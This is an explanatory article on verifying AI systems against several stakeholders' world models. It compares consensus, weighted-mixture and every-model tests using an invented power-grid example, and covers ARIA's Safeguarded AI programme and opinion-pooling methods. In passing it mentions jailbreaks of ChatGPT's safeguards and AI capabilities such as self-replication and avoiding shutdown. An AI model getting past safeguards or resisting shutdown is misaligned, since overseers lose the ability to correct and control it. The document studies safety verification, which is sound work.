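# Shared versus per-stakeholder world models in multi-party AI safety verification

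## What is being verified, and whose predictions count

Safety verification of an AI system means proving mathematically that the system keeps the probability of harm below a stated limit. Every such proof depends on a world model, a mathematical description of what the system's actions will cause. Groups with a stake in the same system, such as a grid operator, its regulator and the towns that would lose power, may predict different consequences from the same behaviour. A verifier can then check the system against one shared model, a weighted average of the groups' models, or each group's own model. A system may pass one check and fail another, so whoever chooses the check also decides whose predictions count.

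### The parts of a safety guarantee

Most of the vocabulary comes from *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), a position paper by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues. They argued that tests alone cannot justify high confidence in powerful AI systems, because testers may fail to find a serious fault. They noted that users got around ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, despite months of evaluation. Their alternative, guaranteed safe AI, combines a world model, a safety specification and a verifier.

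What is being verified is a policy, the rule an AI system uses to choose actions from what it has observed. Formally, a policy takes the history of observations and actions and returns a probability for each possible next action. The world model takes a state and an action and returns probabilities for the next state and for what the system will observe. A safety specification states which outcomes count as harm and how probable harm may be. In the paper's formal version, it assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of policy and world model. Here that number is the probability of harm, and the threshold ε is the highest value the specification allows.

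The verifier computes this number or puts bounds on it. Exact values are often out of reach, so a verifier may return a range, and a policy should then pass only if the top of the range is no higher than ε. The strongest output is a certificate, a checkable proof that the policy meets the specification in the given model. In *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple (2024) argues for certificates because a powerful but untrusted AI system can do the difficult search for a proof, and people need to trust only the small, simple program that checks it.

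A specification needs a world model when it covers events in the world, such as blackouts or injuries, rather than only the system's inputs and outputs. Somebody has to describe how the system's outputs lead to those events, and the certificate holds only as far as that description does. Dalrymple and colleagues offer a simple way to account for doubt about the model. If the model has at most a probability δ of being wrong at each step and the proof covers n steps, a policy that provably meets the specification in the model meets it in reality with probability at least (1 − δ)ⁿ. With δ at one in a thousand and a thousand steps, even a flawless proof guarantees only about a 37% probability of meeting the specification.

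### One model, a distribution or a set

The definition of a guaranteed safe AI system allows a single world model, a set of world models or a probability distribution over them, but it does not assign the models to particular people. Suppose each stakeholder, or party, has its own world model, and let p_i be the probability of harm that party i predicts from a given policy. The options in the definition then give different tests.

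With a single model, one set of predictions stands for everyone. Call its probability of harm p_0. The policy passes the consensus test if

p_0 ≤ ε

The shared model might be one party's own, a negotiated compromise or the work of outside experts.

A distribution over models gives the mixture test. Each party's model receives a weight w_i, none of them negative and all of them adding up to 1, and the policy passes if

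Σ w_i p_i ≤ ε

The sum is the probability of harm that someone would assign if they believed that exactly one party's model is right, and that it is party i's with probability w_i.

A set of models, with no weights, gives the every-model test. The policy passes if

p_i ≤ ε for every i

which amounts to holding the highest of the predictions within the threshold. Dalrymple and colleagues already use this logic on a smaller scale, for human behaviour. They doubt that anyone can build a model of people that is both accurate and easy to interpret, so they suggest listing a set of possible behaviours and having the verifier check the specification against each one. The every-model test makes the same demand of the parties' whole models.

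All of these formulas assume that the parties share one specification; if they also define harm differently, the tests need changing.

### A power-grid example

Suppose a region is considering handing its power grid to an AI controller. Harm means a year with a deadly blackout, and the specification allows 10 such years in every 10,000, an annual probability of 0.001. Engineers have proposed four policies, P, Q, R and S, and parties A, B and C have each predicted how often harm would occur under each policy. If no policy is approved, human operators keep running the grid by hand, which is the fallback. All figures are invented.

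| Policy | A predicts | B predicts | C predicts | Equal-weight average | Middle figure | Yearly saving | Tests passed (ε = 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 8 | 9 | 9 | 8.7 | 9 | £10m | every-model, mixture, consensus |
| Q | 1 | 2 | 40 | 14.3 | 2 | £50m | consensus |
| R | 12 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 3 | £40m | mixture, consensus |
| S | 30 | 30 | 2 | 20.7 | 30 | £60m | none |
| Fallback: manual operation | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | none | none |

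*Predictions are years with harm per 10,000 years.*

The every-model test passes only P, because A's prediction rules out R and C's rules out Q. An equal-weight mixture also passes R, because A's 12 averaged with two 3s is 6. It still rejects Q, because C's 40 is too large for the other two predictions to offset. A consensus model that predicts the middle figure passes P, Q and R, because the middle figure does not depend on how extreme the highest one is. B's prediction is the middle one in every row, so the parties would get this consensus model by adopting B's model.

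If the region then picks the approved policy that saves the most money, it will choose P under the every-model test, saving £10m a year, R under the mixture, saving £40m, and Q under the consensus model, saving £50m. Whether the extra savings are worthwhile depends on who is right. If C is right, Q causes harm four times as often as the threshold allows and twice as often as the human operators do.

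Manual operation also fails every test, so refusal is less safe than it looks. A is the only party whose prediction puts R over the threshold, yet even A expects 12 years with harm under R and 20 under manual operation. If nobody had proposed P, the every-model test would have left the region with manual operation, which all three parties consider more dangerous than R. A specification can take the fallback into account. Dalrymple's sample specification counts only harm to people who would have been unharmed if the controller had done nothing, and caps the probability of that harm at one in 10,000. The example here uses the plain threshold.

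A policy that passes the every-model test also passes any mixture of the same models, because an average cannot exceed its largest term. The rest of the ordering in the table, where the every-model test is strictest and the consensus test most lenient, depends on the particular numbers. If the parties adopt A's model as their consensus, Q passes and R fails, the reverse of the equal-weight mixture. If they adopt C's, S passes, although A and B both predict 30. A deliberately pessimistic shared model that predicted 11 for P would reject the one policy that every party finds safe enough. Changing the weights can also change which policies pass. If A's model has a weight of 0.8 and the others 0.1 each, the average for Q drops to 5 and the average for R rises to 10.2, so the mixture test approves Q and rejects R.

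### Facts, values and a single modeller's doubts

A and C's disagreement about Q is a factual one about how often the lights will go out. Even if they agreed exactly on that frequency, they could still disagree about values. A might not count a short blackout as harm, or C might tolerate blackouts in only 5 years in 10,000. In the guaranteed safe AI framework, predictions belong to the world model, while judgements about what counts as harm and how much of it to accept belong to the specification.

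A stakeholder's yes or no does not reveal whether they disagree about how large a risk is or about how much risk is acceptable. Choo, Goldberg and Teh (2026), in *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries*, study AI deployments that go ahead only if every stakeholder accepts them. Each stakeholder privately scores the options from 0 to 1 and accepts a proposal if its expected score reaches a private threshold. The search algorithm receives only the answers. The every-model test fits this scheme exactly, with 1 − p_i as the score and 1 − ε as the threshold. But different predictions can produce the same answer. Someone who predicts 12 and tolerates 10 refuses the policy, and so does someone who predicts 8 and tolerates 5. Better data on grid failures might persuade the first person, while the second may already share everyone else's forecast and want a safer policy.

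A single modeller can also be unsure. Under Bayesian uncertainty, the modeller assigns probabilities to the possibilities, say a 70% chance that an ageing cable fails in a heatwave, and revises them as evidence comes in. Under Knightian uncertainty, the modeller can list the possibilities but has no good grounds for assigning them probabilities. Dalrymple wants a modelling language that can express both, because some ranges of possibilities have no probability measure. A cautious verifier handles Knightian uncertainty by requiring the guarantee to hold for every possibility on the list.

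The mixture test has the same algebra as Bayesian uncertainty, and the every-model test has the same algebra as Knightian uncertainty, but the problems differ. In the Bayesian case, the modeller's 70% is a belief that evidence can correct, whereas the weight on party A's model need not be anybody's belief, and whoever sets it decides how much influence A has. In the Knightian case, a careful modeller keeps a possibility because she cannot rule it out, whereas under the every-model test C's prediction of 40 counts because C holds it, even if A and B are convinced that they have refuted it.

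The parties can also have their own doubts. A party with Bayesian doubts averages over them to get its p_i. If its model contains a Knightian list, the cautious choice for p_i is the highest probability of harm under any entry on the list.

### What ARIA planned for stakeholders

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research funder, has put £59m into an attempt to make this kind of verification practical. Dalrymple, the first director of its Safeguarded AI programme, published the founding thesis in early 2024. It describes a "gatekeeper", an AI system meant to keep another AI system within agreed safety limits, and names balancing electricity grids as a possible early demonstration.

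Dalrymple's plan included stakeholders through a "sociotechnical gate", where diverse groups would deliberate about acceptable risks and safety specifications, researchers would suggest bargaining solutions, and the process would end in a decision on whether to deploy. In the thesis's workflow diagram, collective deliberation feeds the specifications, while trusted expert groups, scientific papers and data feed the mathematical world models, and human auditors review every change. Dalrymple also preferred early applications in which scientists already broadly agree on how things work. Where they do, the three tests give similar results. A group that distrusted the experts' model could presumably still oppose deployment at the gate, but the thesis has no rule for that case.

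Funding for this strand followed in October 2024, when ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2024), a call for proposals labelled TA1.4, offered £3.4m to between two and six teams. It invited work on bargaining between stakeholders with irreconcilable "goals, risk tolerances, and preferences", on deliberating about risk thresholds, and on eliciting societal risk curves, which plot the frequency of accidents against the number of deaths they cause. These topics concern values, but ARIA also welcomed other lines of work, so a team could have proposed to study conflicting predictions.

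ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists six funded teams, one of which worked on aggregating safety preferences. That work led to *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026), which asks which options a society should consent to, given its members' attitudes. One motivating case is an autonomous energy grid whose operators must decide which actions it may take without human approval. Each voter supplies a utility for every option and a list of the options she approves. She does not separately report her beliefs about what an option would cause, which are already included in its utility.

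Under one of their rules, the disapproval veto core, any one of three voters can block an option if she disapproves of it and prefers more than two thirds of the options to it. To apply this to the grid, suppose the parties rank P, Q, R and S purely by predicted harm and approve whatever falls within the threshold. C then blocks Q, which she ranks below the other three. A cannot block R, because A prefers only half the options to it. A and B can each block S. That leaves P and R, the same pair that the equal-weight mixture approves. The rule does not require determining whether C's objection to Q was a forecast or a preference.

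The programme has since changed course. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that frontier AI had advanced faster than he expected, and that ARIA would stop investing in specialised AI systems and broaden its verification toolkit. ARIA moved the £18m set aside for machine learning into the toolkit. It then dropped a planned round of applications in physical infrastructure and turned to cybersecurity, where it is now funding eight projects with £22m, according to its programme page, *Safeguarded AI*. Grid balancing remains a possible later demonstration.

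Ammann kept the work on stakeholders in *Safeguarded AI*, the revised thesis she issued as the new director in May 2026. That work still mainly concerns how to elicit and aggregate preferences and attitudes to risk, including when information about them is incomplete. Two passages are more relevant to rival models. Ammann wants tools that help stakeholders spell out their assumptions as well as their goals, even when the relevant knowledge is spread across several parties. For scientific models with uncertain causal structure, she suggests that verifiers may need richer ways to represent uncertainty and may have to check for consistency instead of correctness. She does not specify how to choose between conflicting predictions or combine them.

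These documents do not settle whose predictions a verifier should use. The 2024 thesis leans towards a body of models that experts build and people audit, which in practice would mean a consensus test, but neither it nor the later documents provide for a party that rejects the experts' predictions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* divides the work similarly, placing settings with multiple stakeholders under specifying what a system should do and treating verification separately. None of this shows that ARIA has ruled out the other tests. The funded theorists on the projects page of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* include specialists in imprecise probability, the mathematics of reasoning with sets of distributions. Their work may let the toolkit hold several rival models at once, but someone would still have to decide who may add a model to the set.

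## Verifying against one agreed model

The case for a consensus model is mostly practical. A world model detailed enough to certify a grid controller would be a very large document, and people would have to check it. In *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, Kolly and Segerie explained an early version of Dalrymple's programme in which people would check the model line by line, while a version-control system tracked each edit and stored the stakeholders' approvals and disapprovals. If the parties used three models instead of one, they would need three such audits and three certificates.

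A single model also makes the controller easier to supervise. Dalrymple and colleagues want the model, or the relevant parts of it, to be open to audit or run-time monitoring, because designers' assumptions may hold only part of the time. Suppose the proof assumes that a transformer stays below 90°C, and a sensor reads 110°C. The certificate no longer applies, and the operators know they should take over. But they have no guarantee left, whereas a policy certified in three models would still have valid proofs in any models the reading had not refuted.

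The parties need to settle on one model to get these benefits. They could share evidence until they agree, average their opinions, appoint an expert panel, hire a neutral modeller or merge their models mathematically.

### Sharing evidence until opinions converge

The main theoretical reason to expect agreement is a theorem from *Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann, 1976). It applies to two people with the same prior, meaning the same probabilities before either has seen any evidence. If their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities are equal. Common knowledge is a demanding condition, because each person must know the other's probability, know that the other knows hers, know that the other knows that she knows, and so on without end.

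The proof starts from the narrowest fact that is common knowledge between A and C, called K. A's private evidence divides K into separate cases. A's probability of a blackout is common knowledge, so it is the same number, a, in every case. A's probability given K alone is an average over the cases, so it is also a. By the same reasoning, C's probability given K is c. A and C both calculate the probability of a blackout given K from the same prior, so a = c.

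Aumann illustrates this with a coin of unknown bias, where every bias is equally likely at the start. Two people each see one toss. One sees heads and puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3, and the other sees tails and puts it at 1/3. When they exchange these figures, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2. If both had seen heads, both would have said 2/3 and then moved to 3/4.

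Sharing evidence can move people beyond an estimate they already agreed on, which matters for safety when the new estimate crosses a threshold. Suppose everyone starts by expecting harm in 5 years out of 10,000 under some policy. B and C then each discover a different fault, and each discovery multiplies the discoverer's estimate by 1.8, to 9. Both would pass the policy at a threshold of 10. But if the faults are independent evidence, pooling them raises the estimate to about 16, and rejecting the policy based on the consensus model is correct.

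Aaronson's *The Complexity of Agreement* examines whether people fail to agree because they do not talk for long enough. For honest Bayesians with a common prior, he found that the number of messages needed depends on how closely they want to agree, not on how much they know. For two parties to agree to within 5 in 10,000, his general bound is on the order of four million bits, or half a megabyte. The calculations are harder, because his procedure for people with limited computing power takes a time that grows exponentially as the permitted gap shrinks, and he admits that it is not practical. Still, he concluded that complexity is a smaller barrier than it seems, and that the origin of different priors deserves more attention.

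Whether rational people can have different priors is disputed. Aumann cites the economist John Harsanyi, who argued that people who have always received the same information have no rational basis for assigning different probabilities. Aaronson asks anyone who disagrees why they trust their own prior over someone else's, if different genes or a different upbringing would have given them the opposite opinion. That question might make C less confident, but it gives her no way to choose which prior to adopt.

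The theorem also relies on conditions that negotiators would struggle to meet. *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* (Lederman 2015) identifies four assumptions that Aumann's proof uses but his theorem doesn't state. One is that the parties have common knowledge that each of them updates by the standard rule of probability. Knowing each other's numbers is not enough. In one of Aumann's examples, one person's probability is 1/2 and the other's is 1/3, each knows the other's figure, and neither has any reason to change their own. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* points out that whatever makes it hard to share data can also make it hard to establish everyone's honest estimates. A grid operator that would profit from Q has a motive to understate Q's risk, and the towns have a motive to discount what the operator tells them.

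More data may not help either. *Fragility of Asymptotic Agreement under Bayesian Learning* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2008) showed that even slight uncertainty about how to interpret signals can leave people in substantial disagreement after they have observed infinitely many of them. On the grid, A might take ten quiet years as proof that the controller works, while C thinks the region has been lucky with its winters. An eleventh quiet year would not necessarily bring them closer to agreement.

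### Averaging opinions and convening panels

The parties could also agree by compromise. In the statistician Morris DeGroot's 1974 model, each person repeatedly replaces her forecast with an average of everyone's, including her own, weighted by how much she trusts each forecaster.

Suppose A, B and C predict 1, 2 and 40 years with harm per 10,000 under policy Q. A and B each give their own forecast a weight of 0.5, the other's 0.4 and C's 0.1. C gives her own forecast 0.6 and the other two 0.2 each. After one round of averaging, their forecasts are 5.3, 5.4 and 24.6. After two they are about 7.3, 7.3 and 16.9, and eventually all three reach 9.2, so Q passes. Averaging the original forecasts once, with weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, gives the same result. Repeated averaging is therefore a mixture test in which the weights come from the parties' trust in one another.

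Averaging also favours stubborn people. If C gave herself all the weight and never moved, A and B would edge towards her in every round until they too predicted 40. Averaging can also lose information that people would gain by sharing their evidence. If two people have each seen a different flip of the coin land heads, both put the chance of heads at 2/3. Averaging leaves them at 2/3, but pooling the two flips would move them to 3/4.

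The Delphi method discards less of the evidence. Experts give anonymous estimates, see a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and revise their estimates over several rounds. There is good evidence that combining forecasts improves accuracy on questions whose answers can later be checked. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 169 domain experts and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions). The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the 38 of the 172 questions that had known answers by then. On those, the participants' median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than their individual forecasts.

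Aumann thought that reconciling probabilities makes sense when people are implicitly exchanging information, but not when their priors differ innately. In the second case, a panel can still produce a probability, and a verifier can prove that a policy meets the threshold in the panel's model. But that probability is a compromise between the experts, some of whom may have good reason to keep believing something else.

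### An attempt at convergence on AI risk

*Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an FRI project that tested how far discussion narrows a large disagreement about AI. In April and May 2023, FRI brought together 22 people with opposing views on whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts. The 11 concerned participants were domain experts, whom the organisers found through the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, and the effective altruism community.

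For eight weeks the participants read background material, made forecasts and argued online and in video calls. They also looked for cruxes, which are the questions whose answers would change their minds the most. Most of these questions would have answers by 2030. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

| Group | Median forecast before | Median forecast after |
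|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |

Even the concerned group's modest shift was partly due to outside events. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts said they did so because AI risk had started getting attention from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4.

Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not seem to explain the gap. Different expectations about the next few years do not seem to explain it either. One of the best cruxes was whether the evaluation group METR, or a similar body, would find that AI had developed dangerous capabilities such as replicating on its own and avoiding shutdown. The researchers expected the answer to narrow a gap of 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. The groups also agreed that AI would probably outperform people at nearly all economically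 relevant thinking by 2100. But the sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the fact that many species died out after a more intelligent one arrived. The concerned group also put more trust in theoretical arguments with many steps. These look like differences in priors or in how to read evidence, and Aumann's theorem does not help with either.

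If a verifier had to keep this risk below 1%, its verdict would depend on which group had built the model. But parties can reach the same verdict without agreeing on a number, as long as their estimates fall on the same side of the threshold. Some sceptics regarded a 1% risk as high, and one saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1% and a 25% chance of 60% of humanity dying. With a threshold of 0.1%, both groups' final medians would lead to a refusal.

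The study was small, and the organisers recruited people because they disagreed about an event that nobody can observe repeatedly. Engineers arguing over cable failures have test data and should do better. Reports from scientists in other adversarial collaborations are more mixed. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% reported that somebody's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and 41% said it was complicated.

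Later evidence has not established which side has the better model either. Most of the collaboration's questions will resolve in 2030, but there are some early hints in the Forecasting Research Institute's check of the 2022 tournament. Both experts and superforecasters had underestimated AI progress. On four benchmarks, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the results that AI systems achieved, while experts had given 24.6%. That favours the experts on AI, but the two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. Participants' short-term accuracy also had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risk, so a regulator could not use it to decide whose long-term model to adopt.

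### AI forecasters as neutral modellers

Parties who reject one another's world models might accept one written by a machine. In the plan Kolly and Segerie described, advanced language models write the formal world model, and people guide and check the work.

AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people on tournament questions. The forecasting platform Metaculus regularly compares teams of ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reported that the professionals won by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance, compared with 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several AI systems were statistically level with superforecasters on its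 own benchmark. That comparison involves some extrapolation, because FRI had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024.

All 297 scored questions in Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* (2026) concerned events between January and May 2026, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter, so forecasters soon found out whether they were right. Predictions about rare blackouts take much longer to check. If C is right that Q causes harm in 40 years out of 10,000, a century of operation would still have a 67% chance of passing without harm. If A is right that it does so in only 1, the chance is 99%. A hundred years without harm would therefore be weak evidence about which of them to believe.

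Tournaments can also reward habits that are harmful in verification. According to Metaculus' *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026), 38% of the winning bot-makers in its autumn 2025 tournament kept their bots' probabilities between a minimum and a maximum, and winners who did so tended to score higher. This is sensible in a tournament, where one confident mistake can erase a season's gains. But a bot that never goes below 1% would assign every grid policy a probability at least ten times the threshold.

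Choosing a good AI modeller is another problem. In the summer comparison, a team of all 274 bots finished 12 points per question behind the professionals, so the bots' success depended almost entirely on picking the right ones. Metaculus could pick them by their scores, but nobody has a comparable record for rare disasters.

A verifier also needs a model of what would happen under each policy, including policies that nobody has tried, and not just a forecast. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that many machine-learning methods make wrong predictions with high confidence in new situations. An AI system could still help draft a model that all the parties then inspect. The parties would have to agree on who chooses the system, its data and its instructions, since whoever controls the modelling can influence the verdict.

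### Averaging the models step by step

The remaining option is to merge the models mathematically. Averaging their transition probabilities (the chances of moving from one state to the next) at every step is the obvious compromise, but it can produce a model whose predictions contradict everything the parties agree on.

In one example, a policy passes a row of gates one at a time. A is sure that every gate is open, and B is sure that every gate is shut. Averaging their models with equal weights gives each gate an independent 1/2 probability of being open.

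Suppose that harm occurs when two gates differ. A expects both to be open and B expects both to be shut, so each predicts a harm probability of 0. In the averaged model, the first gate can be open and the second shut, or the reverse, and the probability of harm is

½ × ½ + ½ × ½ = ½

Now suppose that harm occurs when eleven gates all match. Both parties are certain of harm. In the averaged model, the gates match only if all eleven are open or all eleven are shut, which has a probability of

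2 × (½)¹¹ = 1/1024

or about 1 in 1,000. This is just below the threshold of 0.001 in the grid example. The consensus test would therefore reject a policy that both parties consider perfectly safe and approve one that both expect to end in certain harm.

The error comes from treating a single disagreement as many separate coin tosses. A and B disagree only about whether the gates are open or shut, and both expect all the gates to be alike. The averaged model drops that shared expectation. Averaging the parties' probabilities for whole histories (complete sequences of gates) would keep it and give 0 and 1.

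A more realistic case is a grid with eleven backup generators, where a blackout occurs only if all of them fail in a severe frost. A is sure that they would all start, and B is sure that the frost would stop every one. Step-by-step averaging gives a blackout probability of (½)¹¹, or 1 in 2,048, although B considers a blackout certain. Adding more backups makes the grid appear safer, even if B is right that they all share the same weakness.

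A panel can make this mistake without averaging any transition probabilities. If experts settle each component's failure rate in a separate Delphi exercise and the modellers then treat the failures as independent, the combined model may leave out a common cause that every expert had in mind. The parties would catch the problem by comparing the finished model's predictions for whole policies with their own. When the model rules out something that every party accepts, they can ask whether it has pooled evidence they held separately, as with the two faults, or has combined their assumptions incorrectly.

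### A model broad enough for everyone

The parties could instead agree on a model that allows each party's predictions and assigns no probabilities to who is right. Dalrymple and colleagues similarly recommend models that, where feasible, err on the safe side by overestimating the range of possible effects.

*Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), argues for ranges of this kind. It argues that uncertainty about AI risk comes mainly from ignorance, not randomness, so a single probability is often the wrong way to express it. For example, if you know that one side of a die has a star and that three others might, the chance of rolling a star is between 1/6 and 4/6. For policy Q, a broad model of the grid would likewise give a range of 1 to 40 years with harm per 10,000.

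The top of that range is the highest of the parties' predictions, so a verifier that requires it to meet the threshold is applying the every-model test, and Q fails. The parties have agreed on a file that contains all their models, but this doesn't resolve their disagreement.

They would also have to combine the models carefully. Suppose the shared model only states that each gate may be open or shut. It then allows one gate to be open and the next shut, which neither party believes possible, and the highest probability of harm from two differing gates becomes 1. That is worse than the 1/2 from averaging, for a policy that both parties consider safe. To match the every-model test, the shared model has to keep A's predictions for all the gates together, and do the same for B's. Auditors would then read one document but still have to check both original models in it.

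## Verifying against a weighted mixture of models

Parties who cannot agree on one model may still agree on how much weight to give each model. The mixture test uses those weights to produce a verdict, but it must combine the models without the contradictions that step-by-step averaging causes.

Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, gave such a method for AI systems that act on behalf of several people with different beliefs. Before the policy takes its first action, the method draws one party's model at random, choosing party i's with probability w_i, and then runs that model for the whole history. Critch and Russell assume that the parties already know one another's beliefs and no longer wish to revise their own, so the mixture handles disagreements that sharing evidence would not resolve.

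Each state of the mixture is a pair (i, s), where i is the party whose model was drawn and s is a state in that model. The probability of starting in (i, s) is w_i times the probability that party i assigns to starting in s. From then on, s changes according to party i's model, and i stays fixed. The AI system receives observations but does not observe i, so i is a hidden variable.

The hidden variable preserves what the parties agree on. If the first gate in the earlier row is open, the draw must have produced A's model, so all the other gates are open too.

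The mixture test multiplies the chance of drawing each model by the chance of harm in that model, adds up the results, and compares the total, Σ w_i p_i, with the threshold.

Koliander, El-Laham and colleagues (2022), in *Fusion of Probability Density Functions*, point out that this is the same calculation as model averaging, in which a statistician treats which model is correct as another unknown. With this formula, the verifier can find an upper bound on harm in each party's model separately and take the weighted average of the bounds, without building the combined model.

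### What a pass guarantees

When the parties share one specification, a policy that passes the every-model test also passes the mixture test, whatever the weights, because an average cannot exceed its largest term. A weaker bound holds in the other direction. Suppose that a policy passes the mixture test. No term in the sum is negative, so no single term can be larger than the whole:

w_i p_i ≤ Σ w_j p_j ≤ ε

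Dividing by w_i gives

p_i ≤ ε / w_i

for every party whose weight is above zero. If the threshold is 1 in 10,000, no party with a weight of 0.1 can see a risk above 1 in 1,000. Even that is possible only if all the other parties predict no harm at all, because any risk they see uses up part of the allowance.

If party j's model is right, passing the mixture test guarantees that the true probability of harm is at most ε/w_j. Passing the every-model test would guarantee a limit of ε. Neither test gives a guarantee if all the models are wrong.

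In the grid example, equal weights and a threshold of 10 years in 10,000 give each party a limit of 30 years, so C's prediction of 40 for policy Q is enough to fail it, whatever A and B predict. But a policy could pass even if one party expects it to cause harm in more than the 20 years predicted for manual operation. To guarantee every party a limit of 20 or less, each would need a weight of at least 0.5, which is possible for two parties but not for three. When n parties share the weights, at least one has a weight of 1/n or less, and therefore a limit of nε or more. With ten equally weighted parties, the mixture test could approve a policy that one of them expects to cause harm in 100 years out of 10,000.

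Lowering the threshold would remove this weakness, but it would also reject policies that all three parties find safe enough, such as Policy P. With equal weights, the threshold would have to be 3.3 to ensure that no party predicts more than 10, and Policy P averages 8.7.

People who dispute the weights can also use a pass to bound their own probability of harm. If an observer gives party i's model a probability of v_i instead of w_i, her probability of harm is at most ε times the largest ratio v_i/w_i. For example, if the official weights are 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1 and she prefers 0.35, 0.35 and 0.3, the largest ratio is 3, so she should expect harm in at most 30 years out of 10,000.

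These limits matter when the parties fix the weights and threshold before anyone has proposed a policy. Once the verifier has calculated every p_i, the parties can look at the individual predictions instead. A designer who wants the cheapest policy that passes has a reason to let the weighted average risk rise to the threshold, and risks that only a low-weight party predicts raise that average least.

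### Averaging probabilities or averaging odds

Statisticians call the weighted average of probabilities a linear pool. The main alternative is the logarithmic pool, also called the geometric pool, which raises each party's probability for an outcome to the power of that party's weight, multiplies the results, and rescales them so that the probabilities of all outcomes sum to 1. If the only outcomes are harm and no harm, the pooled odds of harm are the weighted geometric mean of the parties' odds.

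Suppose two parties with equal weights predict harm probabilities of 1 in 100 and 1 in a million. The linear pool gives

½ × 0.01 + ½ × 0.000001 ≈ 0.005

or about 5 in 1,000. The logarithmic pool gives

√(0.01 × 0.000001) = 0.0001

or about 1 in 10,000, and rescaling barely changes it. At a threshold of 1 in 1,000, the linear pool rejects the policy and the logarithmic pool accepts it.

Estimates of AI risk differ enough that the pooling method matters. The two groups in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* finished with median forecasts of 20% and 0.12%. With equal weights, the linear pool of those figures is about 10% and the logarithmic pool is about 1.7%. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates used the geometric mean of odds to put the risk of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI at about 1.6%. A plain average of the same results would have been 9.7%. Bates argued that plain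 averages mislead when estimates range over several orders of magnitude.

One large estimate can dominate an average, which can make the average a poor description of typical opinion. But a safety threshold limits how often harm happens. If one group estimates a 20% risk of catastrophe and the other 0.12%, someone who thinks the two are equally likely to be right should put the probability at about 10%.

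The logarithmic pool has a good record in forecasting. In 2014, Ville Satopää and colleagues tested several methods on 1,300 forecasters' answers to 69 geopolitical questions, and the geometric mean of odds was more accurate than the average probability. Those results help in choosing a forecasting method, but 69 questions are too few to show which pool handles a 1-in-10,000 risk better.

For safety verification, the bigger problem is that the logarithmic pool has no equivalent of the limit ε/w_i, so a party that is confident enough of safety can offset almost any other party's high estimate of risk. Suppose one party puts the probability of harm at 1 in 2, and another with the same weight puts it at 1 in 100 million. The pooled risk is 1 in 10,000, which passes a threshold of 1 in 1,000.

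A party that considers harm impossible forces the pooled risk to zero, because zero raised to any positive power is zero, and so is its product with anything else. Koliander and colleagues call this a "veto property". It lets the least worried party force a policy's approval, whereas under the every-model test the most worried party can block it. If A is certain of safety and B is certain of harm, every outcome has a zero from one of them, and the pooled probabilities are undefined. *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (Dietrich and List, 2014) avoids this by requiring every party to give every possible outcome a nonzero probability.

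That requirement only moves the problem to the choice of a minimum probability. Suppose B gives harm a probability of 1 in 100 and A gives it zero. Replacing A's zero with 1 in 1,000 gives a pooled risk of about 3 in 1,000, while replacing it with 1 in a million gives 1 in 10,000. If the threshold is 1 in 1,000, the same policy would fail with the first minimum and pass with the second, although nobody has learned anything new about it.

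Koliander and colleagues describe a family of pools between the logarithmic and the linear, and suggest that a risk-averse user might prefer those nearer the linear end. All of them except the logarithmic pool give an outcome a positive probability if any party with a positive weight does. Unlike the logarithmic pool, the linear pool is biased towards alarmed parties, which at least errs on the side of caution in a safety test. If one of ten equally weighted parties predicts a 1% risk, the pooled risk cannot fall below 0.1%, however good the other nine parties' reasons are.

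### Properties that separate the pools

Much of the literature compares pools by axioms, which are properties that a good pool should arguably have. One axiom requires the pooled probability of an event, such as a blackout, to depend only on the probabilities the parties give that event. The linear pool satisfies this axiom by definition. The logarithmic pool can violate it when there are more than two outcomes, and may then even change a probability on which all the parties agree. Elkin and Pettigrew's *Opinion Pooling* gives an example in which two people both put the chance of no rain at 50% but disagree about whether any rain would be heavy or light. The logarithmic pool over the three outcomes (no rain, light rain and heavy rain) puts the chance of no rain at 52%.

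The same effect can hide a danger. Suppose A expects frost to cause 16 blackout years in 10,000 and cyberattacks to cause 1, while B expects the reverse. They agree about everything else, and both predict 17 years with harm. The logarithmic pool gives each cause √(16 × 1) = 4, for a total of about 8. At a threshold of 10, the policy passes even though both parties consider it too dangerous. If the modeller had recorded only whether there was a blackout, the pool would have given 17 and the policy would have failed.

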